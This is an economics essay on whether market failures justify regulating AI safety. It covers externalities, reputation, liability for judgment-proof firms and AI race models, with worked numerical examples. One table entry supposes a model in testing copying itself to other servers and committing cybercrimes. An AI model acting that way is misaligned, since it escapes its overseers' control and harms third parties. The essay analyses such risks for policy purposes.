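# Market failure and brand reputation in the case for regulating AI safety

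## The argument and what it has to show

The economic case for regulating AI safety is that developers will tend to spend too little on testing and safeguards, because they pay for these measures while much of the harm prevented would fall on other people. Economists have made the same argument about factories, cars and medicines, and have long faced the same reply, that a company selling dangerous products loses customers and that fear of this leads companies to take many of the precautions a rule would require. How well this reply applies to AI depends on the kind of harm.

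A release from the autumn of 2026 has most of the elements of the argument. On October 23 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large language model, and promised to publish its weights, the files that let outsiders run and modify a model on their own computers. The weights were out by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected the model to become the strongest open-weight model in the world, ahead of recent ones from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta. Such a lead lasts only until a rival's next release, so Moonshot had an obvious reason to move quickly.

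The model is also good at attacking software. It scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, more than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A similar version without the company's risk-reduction measures, chiefly the removal of hacking-related training data, scored 90.5%. Moonshot therefore gave up some hacking ability for safety, and it argues that open weights help organisations find vulnerabilities in their own software. But it cannot recall the files and can do little to monitor how people use them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. If a criminal uses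 K3.1 Pro to break into a hospital's records, the patients are third parties, meaning people whom a product harms although they have no dealings with the company that made it.

Nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether it would have gone lower than 81% if it had to compensate those patients. Concern for its reputation may have led it to go as far as it did, and so may the export controls on AI hacking tools that China had proposed the week before.

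### Four ways the market can fail

A market failure occurs when self-interested buying and selling leaves society worse off than an achievable alternative would. An imperfect market has failed in this sense only if some real court, regulator or agreement could do better. In AI safety the alleged failure is underinvestment, which means spending less on preventing harm than the amount that minimises the total of prevention costs and expected harm to everyone. A company can spend enough and still leave some risk of harm, because past some point another month of testing costs more than the harm it would prevent.

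Comparing budgets therefore does little to show that companies underinvest in safety. Kolt (2024) wrote that the AI industry overwhelmingly puts capabilities ahead of safety, and called the resulting underinvestment a market failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same observation about spending. Both are probably right about the ratio, but a carmaker may spend more on engines than on brakes and still build good brakes. To show underinvestment, one has to explain why a company would stop spending on safety sooner than society would want, and the literature offers four reasons.

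The best-known market failure is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase, as well as the driver, who could have bought another make. AI has already caused harm of this kind to people who never used the product. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a feature that let users of the social network X alter photographs of real people. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate comes from a random sample of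 20,000 images, which, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* noted, could not show how many of the people depicted had consented. Some plainly had not. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom found that abusers had used high-school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

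A market can also fail the people who do buy. Customers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one will not pay extra for the safe one, so the company that made it cannot recover what it spent on safety. How much this affects AI buyers is debatable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks that ordinary users can judge everyday reliability fairly well, since reviewers and public benchmarks document how often chatbots make things up, but that a business that builds a model deep into its operations has great difficulty foreseeing the consequences. Investors seem no better placed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small,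 but it suggests that investors may fail to reward safety even when they value it, because they have trouble telling which companies are safer.

Another weakness of safety research as an investment is that rivals can copy it. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model, and four competitors adopt the method from the published paper. The public benefits from the method in five products, but the laboratory earns a return on only one. The copying is good for everyone, but the prospect of it makes the $10 million harder to justify beforehand. Trout argues that exploratory safety research fits this pattern closely, because the costs come early and the results are ideas, which spread to rivals more easily than machines do. He exempts much routine work, such as refining established training methods.

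Finally, a company may misjudge its own risks. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic, and investors who look for a few enormous successes reward them for it. Trout adds a selection effect that economists call the winner's curse. When several companies estimate a danger differently, the one willing to build the most powerful system fastest is likely to have underestimated it. Companies soon correct such errors when faults are frequent, but they may go years without a rare catastrophe whatever precautions they take. The evidence for overconfidence comes mostly from studies of entrepreneurs in general, so it suggests that AI companies are likely to make this error but does not show how large the error is.

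### The argument in steps, and the reply

With these pieces the case for regulation runs as follows.

1. An AI company can lower the expected harm from a release by spending money or time on precautions.
2. Part of that harm would fall on people other than the company.
3. The company goes on spending only as long as each extra dollar of precaution saves it at least a dollar.
4. An extra dollar of precaution saves the company less than it saves society as a whole, even after counting the customers it would lose and the damages it would pay.
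5. Therefore the company underinvests in safety.
6. Some rule that a government could actually write and enforce would bring spending closer to the right level, and would do more good than harm.
7. Therefore the government should adopt such a rule.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. Premise 3 is a simplification, since people who run and work for companies often care whether their products hurt people. Askell and colleagues adopt the premise as a kind of worst case and say they do not find it plausible.

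Defenders of the reputation reply dispute premise 4. They can accept that strangers get hurt, but they deny that the company escapes with little loss, because its counterparties will punish it. A counterparty is someone who deals with the company and can change the terms, such as a customer, supplier, employee, lender or investor. The reputational penalty is the value a company loses because counterparties leave or demand better terms, apart from fines, damages and repair costs. A favourite example is Apple's flawed 2012 Maps app, which is said to have driven users away for years. If the penalty for an unsafe AI release is large enough, and if precautions reliably reduce the chance of incurring it, then the company will behave much as though it bore the harm itself, and step 5 no longer follows.

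This objection is serious for harm to the company's own customers. Trout reviews the economic theory and finds that reputation can often stand in for missing information about a product's safety, although it works less well as competition increases. He also finds that market pressure restrains accidents to customers better than accidents to outsiders. More steps are needed when outsiders are harmed, because the company's counterparties have to hear of the harm, trace it to the right company, and care enough to go elsewhere.

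In the Grok case, some of the customers were asking for the pictures, a difficulty that people who make the reply rarely address. Virginia, which sued over the pictures in November 2026, alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits", though no court has yet ruled on the allegation. Harrison Dupré reports that Musk praised X's growth in users while the images spread. Where customers want the harmful output, the cautious company risks losing them, and any reputational penalty for supplying it must come from advertisers, employees, investors or users who object to it.

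Reputation also does little to correct overconfidence. A founder who believes an accident will not happen has little reason to fear the scandal it would cause.

A separate objection is to premise 6. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that markets usually undersupply innovation as well, and that overly strong rules make this worse and reduce experimentation. Someone could accept that every AI company underinvests in safety and still oppose a particular rule for this reason. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, take an intermediate position. They treat AI risk as a market failure, but argue that markets already govern AI in part, for instance through insurance, and that public policy can work with those forces.

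### What researchers have established so far

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, stated both sides of the dispute early and unusually fairly. They begin with a position close to the reply. If buyers know how safe a product is, whether in advance or from watching it fail, and if they prefer safety and act on that preference, they will refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years then has good reason to be careful. In their account, such incentives come from market forces, liability (a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened) and regulation by government or by the industry itself.

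Askell and colleagues then argue that each source may be weak for AI. Market forces depend on informed buyers, but buyers cannot inspect a complex machine-learning model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if the failure is irreversible. Liability works only if victims can identify a culprit who has enough money to compensate them. A general loss of trust in online sources has no identifiable culprit, and a catastrophe could cost more than a company and its insurer can pay. Regulation needs officials who understand the technology, and companies can move to another country. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which publicly called for regulation of facial recognition. They explain that a company may want to build in safeguards, partly to protect its reputation, but find that they cost more than they return while no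 law makes anyone pay for misuse.

They expect competition to weaken these incentives further, through a race to the bottom in which each company cuts safety to keep up with rivals, even though all would prefer that none did. Drug companies also gain a lot from being early, yet they do not race in this way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made drug companies bear the consequences of their failures. This matters for the reply, because an established industry's safety record cannot show what reputation achieves alone when regulation, self-regulation and liability have also contributed to it.

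The paper's argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of what an unsafe release would cost an AI company. It also assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist.

The International AI Safety Reports, which summarise the research for governments and are chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are a fair guide to what has been added to the argument since. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential AI harms to those of pollution and tobacco, because society may bear the costs instead of the developer. According to the report, delay and uncertainty are likely to make underinvestment worse, because developers pay for safety now and the benefits come later, if at all. The report also notes that a model costs a great deal to train but very little to serve to one more user. Economic theory and studies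 of other industries suggest that companies in highly competitive markets of this type underinvest in safety, as early airlines with thin margins sometimes did.

The same passage includes the reply that releasing risky models could damage user trust and a company's reputation, which might create stronger incentives for safety than short-term competition would suggest. The writers cite no study for this point. On the other side, they acknowledge that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking".

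Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition, treat market failures as a separate category of obstacles to managing AI risk. They reason that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Non-consensual intimate imagery is, in their view, a typical market failure because the cost of developing the product does not include the harm to victims. They add that companies risk losing market share if they delay a release for more testing, and that it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Their account of market failures does not mention reputation. The omission does not show a change of mind, but neither edition gives evidence of how strongly reputation counteracts these failures.

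Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has since studied the question directly, using a mathematical model but no data on actual spending. In it, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the paper assumes that the supplier's does not. The supplier still has some reason to make its language model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one. But it keeps only part of that gain after bargaining, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit.

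Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that it costs a firm money. The supplier can therefore fall short on safety in the model even before outsiders' own losses are counted. A defender of the reply would challenge the assumption that blame stops at the travel agency, since customers may well blame a well-known supplier too.

Testing premise 4 for a particular kind of AI harm starts with whether the harm falls on customers, who can leave, or on third parties, who cannot. The next questions are how much of the total harm the company itself would pay for, and whether competition pushes its safety spending below or above the level it would choose on its own. It makes sense only then to ask how much the reputational penalty adds and whether it closes the gap. If a gap remains, premise 6 still has to be settled by asking which rule (a minimum safety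 standard, wider liability or compulsory insurance) would leave people better off than the market did.

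## How to calculate the shortfall in a company's safety spending

How much of an accident's cost comes back to the company depends largely on whom it hurts and how badly. Trout sorts accidents by these two facts. The victims are either customers or third parties, and the accidents are either small and frequent or rare and catastrophic, which for him means a sudden loss of more than $100 million. His AI examples, slightly shortened, are these:

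| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user takes bad advice from a chatbot and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Rare and catastrophic | One company's coding agent puts a bug into another company's core platform, and systems shut down widely | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

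Customers can leave or pay less, but third parties depend mostly on the courts, so the table puts the two groups in separate columns. It also has separate rows for small accidents and catastrophes, because a company can usually pay for a small accident, but a catastrophe may cost more than the company owns.

Many accidents belong in more than one cell. If a coding agent brings down an airline's booking system, the airline is a customer but its stranded passengers are third parties, so an analyst has to divide the harm between the columns. Trout leaves out deliberate misuse, arguing that nobody can insure against their own attacks. That reason concerns insurance, so a calculation of the shortfall should still include misuse. The harm to people in Grok's sexualised pictures belongs in the top right-hand cell, where "small" means only that each case falls far below $100 million. Slow and diffuse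 harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, fit none of the cells well.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is preparing a release that could cause a catastrophe for third parties. The numbers are invented and in millions of dollars. The accident would do 10,000 of harm, or $10 billion. Without precautions its chance is 10%, and spending x on precautions lowers the chance to

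p(x) = 0.10 / (1 + x/10).

The first 10 spent on safety halves the risk from 10% to 5%. Halving it again takes another 20, and halving it a third time takes another 40, so each halving costs twice as much as the one before.

The rule for choosing x comes from the standard economic model of accidents, which Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used to study injurers who cannot pay. A decision-maker who would lose L in the accident minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected loss, or

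x + p(x)L.

The formula for p(x) simplifies to 1/(10 + x), so one more unit of spending reduces the expected loss by L/(10 + x)². Spending is worthwhile until this saving has fallen to 1, which happens when 10 + x equals the square root of L. Hence

x = √L − 10 and p = 1/√L.

If L is 100 or less, the decision-maker spends nothing.

For society, L is the full 10,000. The best choice is to spend 90, which leaves a 1% risk and an expected harm of 100, for a total cost of 190. Spending another 10 would reduce the expected harm by only about 9.

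Suppose instead that an accident would cost the company only 400 in damages and nothing else. It spends 10 on precautions and stops at a 5% risk. This makes sense for the company, because its precautions and expected damages add up to just 30. The total cost to everyone is 510, which is the 10 spent on precautions plus a 5% chance of losing 10,000. One more unit of precaution would save society 25 but the company only 1.

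| Loss the company bears | It spends | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or less | 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 10 | 5% | 500 | 510 |
| 2,500 | 40 | 2% | 200 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 1% | 100 | 190 |

The company that bears 400 underspends by 80, and this costs society 320. A real calculation of L would add the company's own repair bills and the reputational penalty to the damages.

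The company that bears 2,500, a quarter of the harm, spends less than half of what it should, yet the total cost is only 50 above the minimum. This somewhat supports the reputation reply, because a penalty far smaller than the harm could prevent most of the waste if the early precautions are the most effective ones.

The curve p(x) is the weakest part of any real estimate. If the starting risk is p₀ and it takes k of spending to halve it, the best level of spending is x = √(p₀kL) − k. If the first halving in the example cost 100 instead of 10, society's best spending would rise to about 216, while the company facing 400 in damages would spend nothing. An analyst who is unsure how well precautions work is therefore unsure how large the shortfall is, even with perfect figures for harm and damages.

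The company must also decide whether to release the model. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose no more than $100 million. In the AI example, the company goes ahead with any release that earns it more than 30. If the release earns it 100 and benefits nobody else, society ends up 410 worse off. Comparing safety budgets would miss most of this loss, since it may have been best not to release the model.

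### When the company cannot pay

Making the company liable for all 10,000 would remedy the shortfall only if the company has 10,000 to lose. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages it might owe, and Shavell shows why the threat of those damages then deters it less. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

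Suppose the developer is worth 2,500 and is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay for the harm however careful it was. It can lose no more than 2,500, so it never spends more than 40 on safety, even if a court could award 10,000 or a million. Concern for its reputation doesn't raise this limit, because damages and lost business together cannot cost the owners more than the whole company.

A negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it took too little care, does better. Suppose the courts require the company to spend 90 on precautions. It can spend 90 and owe nothing, or spend 40 and run a 2% risk of losing 2,500, an expected loss of 50 that brings its average cost to 90 as well. A company worth exactly 2,500 is indifferent, and one worth slightly more complies, even though it could not pay for the accident. Shavell proves the general result. But the court has to know that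 90 is the right amount.

Trout asked in 2025 whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups probably could not, although their finances change so fast that any such assessment is soon out of date. He concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay damages was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

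He may be right about the motives. But $20 billion is the most that insurers will cover, which is a poor guide to how much harm AI might do. A company worth $2 trillion that faces a $10 trillion catastrophe is in much the same position as the developer in the example.

A company's worth has to include its future profits, because the owners lose those too in a bankruptcy. Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing future profits can make firms very or even excessively careful if an accident is the main threat to their survival. If the main threat is poor profits, firms take less care than the simple model predicts, because precautions use up scarce money. A start-up short of cash may therefore spend less on safety than its valuation suggests.

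A company at risk of bankruptcy may also take too much care rather than too little, as Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*. If it pays for precautions from the same funds that would compensate victims, then in a bankruptcy part of its safety spending has come out of the victims' compensation. At a 2% risk of accident, each dollar of testing effectively costs the owners only 98 cents. The company now minimises x + p(x)(2,500 − x), and its spending rises from 40 to about 40.1. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that the effect is less important when harm is less probable. It can matter for a firm that runs a high risk of failure, but hardly at all for rare catastrophes.

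The type of precaution makes more difference. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, distinguish measures that prevent accidents, such as a ship's navigation equipment, from measures that limit damage, such as its lifeboats. They find that a judgment-proof shipowner may buy no lifeboats and may even spend more than the ideal amount on navigation.

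The AI developer might have a similar choice. Suppose it could spend 10 on a way to withdraw the model quickly, which would reduce the harm from 10,000 to 5,000. At a 2% risk, this would save society 100 on average but save the company nothing, because an accident would wipe out its 2,500 either way. The company would pay for the measure only if it reduced the harm to 2,000 or less.

### Evidence from polluters

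Much of the evidence that companies with limited assets take less care comes from environmental liability. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to test whether small drillers had been running risks they could not pay for. If so, they would have to change more than large drillers. Small drillers' violations of water-protection rules did fall noticeably, while large drillers' violations showed no meaningful change (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

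Boomhower reports in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* that, statewide, violations per lease fell by 25% and well blowouts per active drilling rig by 69%. Among firms leaving the industry, the number of wells per lease abandoned without proper sealing fell by 65%. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated a smaller fall in blowouts, of 51%. Some of the improvement came from producers leaving the industry. About 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year the requirement took effect, up from 17% the year before. The law therefore also reduced the amount of risky activity, as one would expect from Shavell's model.

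Large companies, too, can avoid liability by moving the danger to someone with less to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this is especially tempting when a hazard takes years to cause disease, because a small firm may have disappeared before anyone sues. They linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors of the American economy between 1967 and 1980.

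Their explanation is plausible but contested, since heavier liability could draw in new firms for ordinary market reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic releases under state pollution laws, found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes, but they did not necessarily grow in number. Liability can work fairly well on average while leaving the worst risks with the firms least able to pay damages.

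A more recent study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026), by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman, tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a transfer, the new owners of idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have sealed them than owners whose wells had not changed hands. Small firms were especially unlikely to seal them. Some transfers have an innocent explanation, because a small firm with lower costs can profitably run an old well for longer.

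*Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes an extreme case, Diversified Energy, which had a market value of $1.14 billion and owned about 68,000 wells that would cost an estimated $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion to seal. Chevron and the gas producer EQT had sold it large portfolios of ageing wells. In 2021 Pennsylvania's regulator agreed to let the company seal just 50 abandoned wells a year. At that rate, sealing all its wells in the state would take about 740 years. Macey and colleagues think that regulators hold back because strict enforcement could bankrupt such a company and leave taxpayers with the bill. If they are right, liability beyond what a company is worth can weaken enforcement, as well as adding nothing to deterrence.

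None of this research concerns AI. Sealing an old well is a predictable expense, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen, so the blowouts are a closer parallel. A large AI developer could leave the most dangerous uses of its model to small firms with few assets, as oil companies have done with ageing wells.

### Shared danger and ignorance

An objection raised on the EA Forum, a discussion site associated with the effective altruism movement, applies to the whole calculation. If AI could wipe out humanity, its developers would die too, so it is unclear why a rational and well-informed developer would take the risk. On this view, the deeper problem is ignorance, because the long-term effects of widespread AI use are hard to predict.

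Developers share this danger but do not bear all of it. Suppose an accident would kill everyone, and value each life at 10, or $10 million. A company that counts only the lives of its 5,000 employees faces a loss of 50,000. By the formula, it spends about 214 and accepts a risk of roughly 1 in 224. Counting all 8 billion people, the best choice would be to spend about 283,000, or $283 billion, and accept a risk of roughly 1 in 283,000. These figures are not literal estimates, because the invented curve was never meant for stakes this large and putting a price on human extinction makes little sense. But they show that people can be quite frightened for themselves and still take far too little care to protect everyone.

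The objection is right that shared danger gives the company an incentive to spend on safety. In this example it raises the company's spending from 10 to 214, and most third-party harms have no such effect. Shared danger can remove the shortfall entirely if those in charge value strangers' lives as they value their own. The shortfall also disappears when a precaution is so cheap and effective that self-interest is enough. If a safeguard costing 20 would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction, a company that counted only the harm to its employees would avoid an average loss of 500, so it would buy the safeguard.

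*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist trained at the University of Chicago, argues that competition could keep people working on superhuman AI even if they all recognised the danger, because anyone who stopped would be replaced. A reader replied that this might justify an employee in staying, but asked why a chief executive who valued survival would continue, given the power to redirect the company's resources. The reply has force, but if a rival would release something equally dangerous anyway, the company's own precautions reduce the total risk by less, and the company has less self-interested reason to spend on them.

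Ignorance can cause underspending without any externality. Suppose the company must pay for all 10,000 of harm, and can, but believes the risk to be a tenth of what it is. It then spends only 21.6 and leaves a true risk of about 3.2%. The two problems also compound each other:

| | Company bears 400 | Company bears 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is a tenth of its true size | Spends 0; total cost 1,000 | Spends 21.6; total cost 338 |
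| Knows the true risk | Spends 10; total cost 510 | Spends 90; total cost 190 |

These problems need different remedies. Better testing, incident reports and research can correct a mistaken belief, but a perfectly informed company that bears only 400 will still spend 10. Making the company pay for the whole harm corrects that incentive but not the mistaken belief. In principle a court could compensate for the mistake by awarding ten times the harm, but it would have to know the size of the mistake, and the company would have to be able to pay 100,000. If officials are as ignorant as the company, they cannot calculate the right damages or the right tax, which strengthens the case for paying for research first.

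A company that bears little of the harm has little reason to find out how large the risk is, so ignorance is not a separate problem, contrary to the objection. For the company that bears 400 and underestimates the danger, a study revealing the true risk would be worth 10, because it would reduce the company's expected costs from 40 to 30. If the study costs 50, the company will not pay for it, even though society would gain 490, nearly ten times the price.

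### Common errors

An analyst has to add up the harm to customers and outsiders, the two columns of Trout's matrix, before asking how much of the total the company bears. The easiest mistake is to count only the harm to customers. Suppose the 400 in the example is what the company owes its own customers, and the other 9,600 falls on outsiders who cannot recover anything. An analyst who ignores the outsiders will see that the company compensates its customers in full and conclude that its safety spending of 10 is exactly right. The market for the product may also look healthy, since the buyers are content and the seller pays its debts.

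The shortfall is also smaller than the total harm, though people tend to equate the two. The company's current spending leaves $500 million of expected harm. The best possible spending would still leave $100 million, and the extra precautions would cost $80 million. The avoidable loss is therefore $320 million, not the full $500 million or the $10 billion of harm from an actual accident. A single accident is weak evidence of underinvestment, since one in a hundred such releases would end in disaster even if the company spent the full $90 million.

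Benefits to outsiders are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the company's accounts either. A release that earns the company 100 and is worth another 600 to users and the public is worth having even at a total cost of 510, though better precautions would make it more valuable. These benefits also affect how much the company should spend on precautions when safety work delays or weakens a useful product. If each dollar of precaution costs outsiders another three dollars in lost benefits, the best level of spending for society falls from 90 to 40. The company worth 2,500 would already spend 40 under full liability, so it no longer has a shortfall.

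The shortfall is larger when safety work also benefits outsiders, as it can. If rivals copy the company's methods, and each dollar it spends prevents half a dollar of harm from their products, the best amount for it to spend from society's point of view rises to about 131. If the company faced only 400 in damages, it would still spend 10, because it saves nothing by preventing harm from rivals' products.

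## How to allow for competition between developers

The developer in the worked example chose its precautions as if it had no rivals. With rivals, safety spending may also lose the company customers if testing delays the release, or win it customers if buyers notice that the product is safer. Suppose again that an accident would cost the company $400 million, so that without rivals it would spend $10 million on precautions. If every dollar of testing also loses it three dollars in sales to faster rivals, it spends nothing. If instead each percentage point off the chance of an accident brings in another $12 million in sales from buyers who care about the risk, it spends $30 million. The best amount for society is still $90 million in both cases, provided that the rivals' products are as good and as safe, because a sale that moves from one company to another is no loss overall.

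Competition can therefore widen or narrow the shortfall. Economists have modelled both cases, and the models differ mainly in what a company gains by being first and whether anyone rewards it for being safe.

### The race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s, and otherwise ends in a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others. The paper calls e "enmity", but for companies it can stand for the part of the prize they lose by not being first.

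Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth s × e, since the prize depends on the AI working. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

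s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If μ = 1 and the loser gets nothing (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and disaster is as likely as success. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If coming second is worth half as much as coming first (e = 0.5), two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but with five teams it falls only to 60%. The race depends on a large advantage from being first, which Armstrong and colleagues assume without trying to demonstrate. It also depends on how much speed a team can gain by cutting corners. If skill matters more (μ = 2), two teams take every precaution even when the loser gets nothing.

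The model is a problem for anyone who relies on reputation to keep AI safe. A team that causes a disaster loses everything, so no reputational penalty could be larger. The teams still race, because when e = 1 they also lose everything if another team wins. Better information increases the risk. If the two teams in the example learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

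Some weak experimental evidence points the same way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The preregistered predictions were that a higher maximum would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and players took as many risks at 60% as at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so and, less consistently,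 when they had fallen behind.

Patterns that researchers find after their main predictions fail are only suggestive, and players in a short game may not behave like companies. Still, the player who took the risk bore the setback, much as a company would bear a reputational penalty, and making the setback 50% larger had no measurable effect.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two motives for speed that race models usually combine. Companies want the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The paper borrows a scenario in which three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, the laboratories would take 69 months and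 the risk would be about 4%. Removing the prize, while each laboratory still ignored the danger to the others, would close more than nine-tenths of that gap in risk. If the scenario starts from a 25% risk, removing the prize would close 69% of the gap. Both shares are smaller if the laboratories already take account of the danger to one another before the prize is removed.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would explain this, so the prize was bound to look important. A more useful result is that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Devoting more computing power to safety is also a poor substitute for time in this model. If every laboratory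 had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, but could still race, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

In practice, companies compete over when to release a product as well as how much to spend on it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two companies that can each sell a new AI product over two periods. If a company releases in the first period, everyone finds out whether its product is safe. If the product is unsafe, it causes a disaster, the company pays for the disaster, and the product leaves the market. A company that waits can test its product privately during the first period. If only one company releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters, which is its first-mover advantage.

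Some invented numbers show how this leads to a race. Suppose the market is worth 100 in each period, a disaster costs 500, and each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Tests are perfect, and a company that goes first keeps 80% of the market. Companies that release together split the sales and the cost of a disaster. Finally, the two products are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. A company can then expect these profits:

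| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 40 | 16 |
| Company releases early | 44 | 30 |

Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products and earn 30 each, when they could have earned 40 each if both had waited. Competition has made them less careful than would be best for their own profits, even ignoring the harm to outsiders.

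The similarity of the products matters because a head start benefits the first mover only if both products are safe. If the rival's product turns out to be unsafe, it never reaches the market, and the head start was unnecessary. The chance that both are safe is 80% if the products share the same faults, but only 64% if their risks are independent. The expected gain from going first is therefore 24 with shared faults and 19.2 with independent risks, while the expected loss from selling an untested product for one period is 20. Neither company would therefore go first alone if the risks are independent.

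Either company would still release if it expected its rival to, because the two would split the loss of 20 and it would avoid being left with a fifth of the market. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. It is equally stable for both companies to wait, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues think AI products are unusually likely to share faults, because developers now adapt most language systems from a small set of underlying models.

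If the products are identical and each company trusts the other to wait, a reputational penalty of just over 20, on top of the 500, would be enough to stop the race. The penalty would have to exceed 140 for a company to wait whatever its rival did, partly because companies that fail together share the blame. A penalty that looks adequate for one company on its own may therefore be much too small for two that distrust each other.

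The opposite problem arises when tests are poor and the first-mover advantage is small. Suppose tests catch only 70% of unsafe products, a disaster costs 700, and the first mover keeps only 60% of the market. A company that released alone would lose 12 on average. Its rival would learn whether the shared technology was safe without taking the risk itself, and would earn 32. If both wait, each earns about 4. Neither company will therefore release first, even though their combined earnings would be higher if one did.

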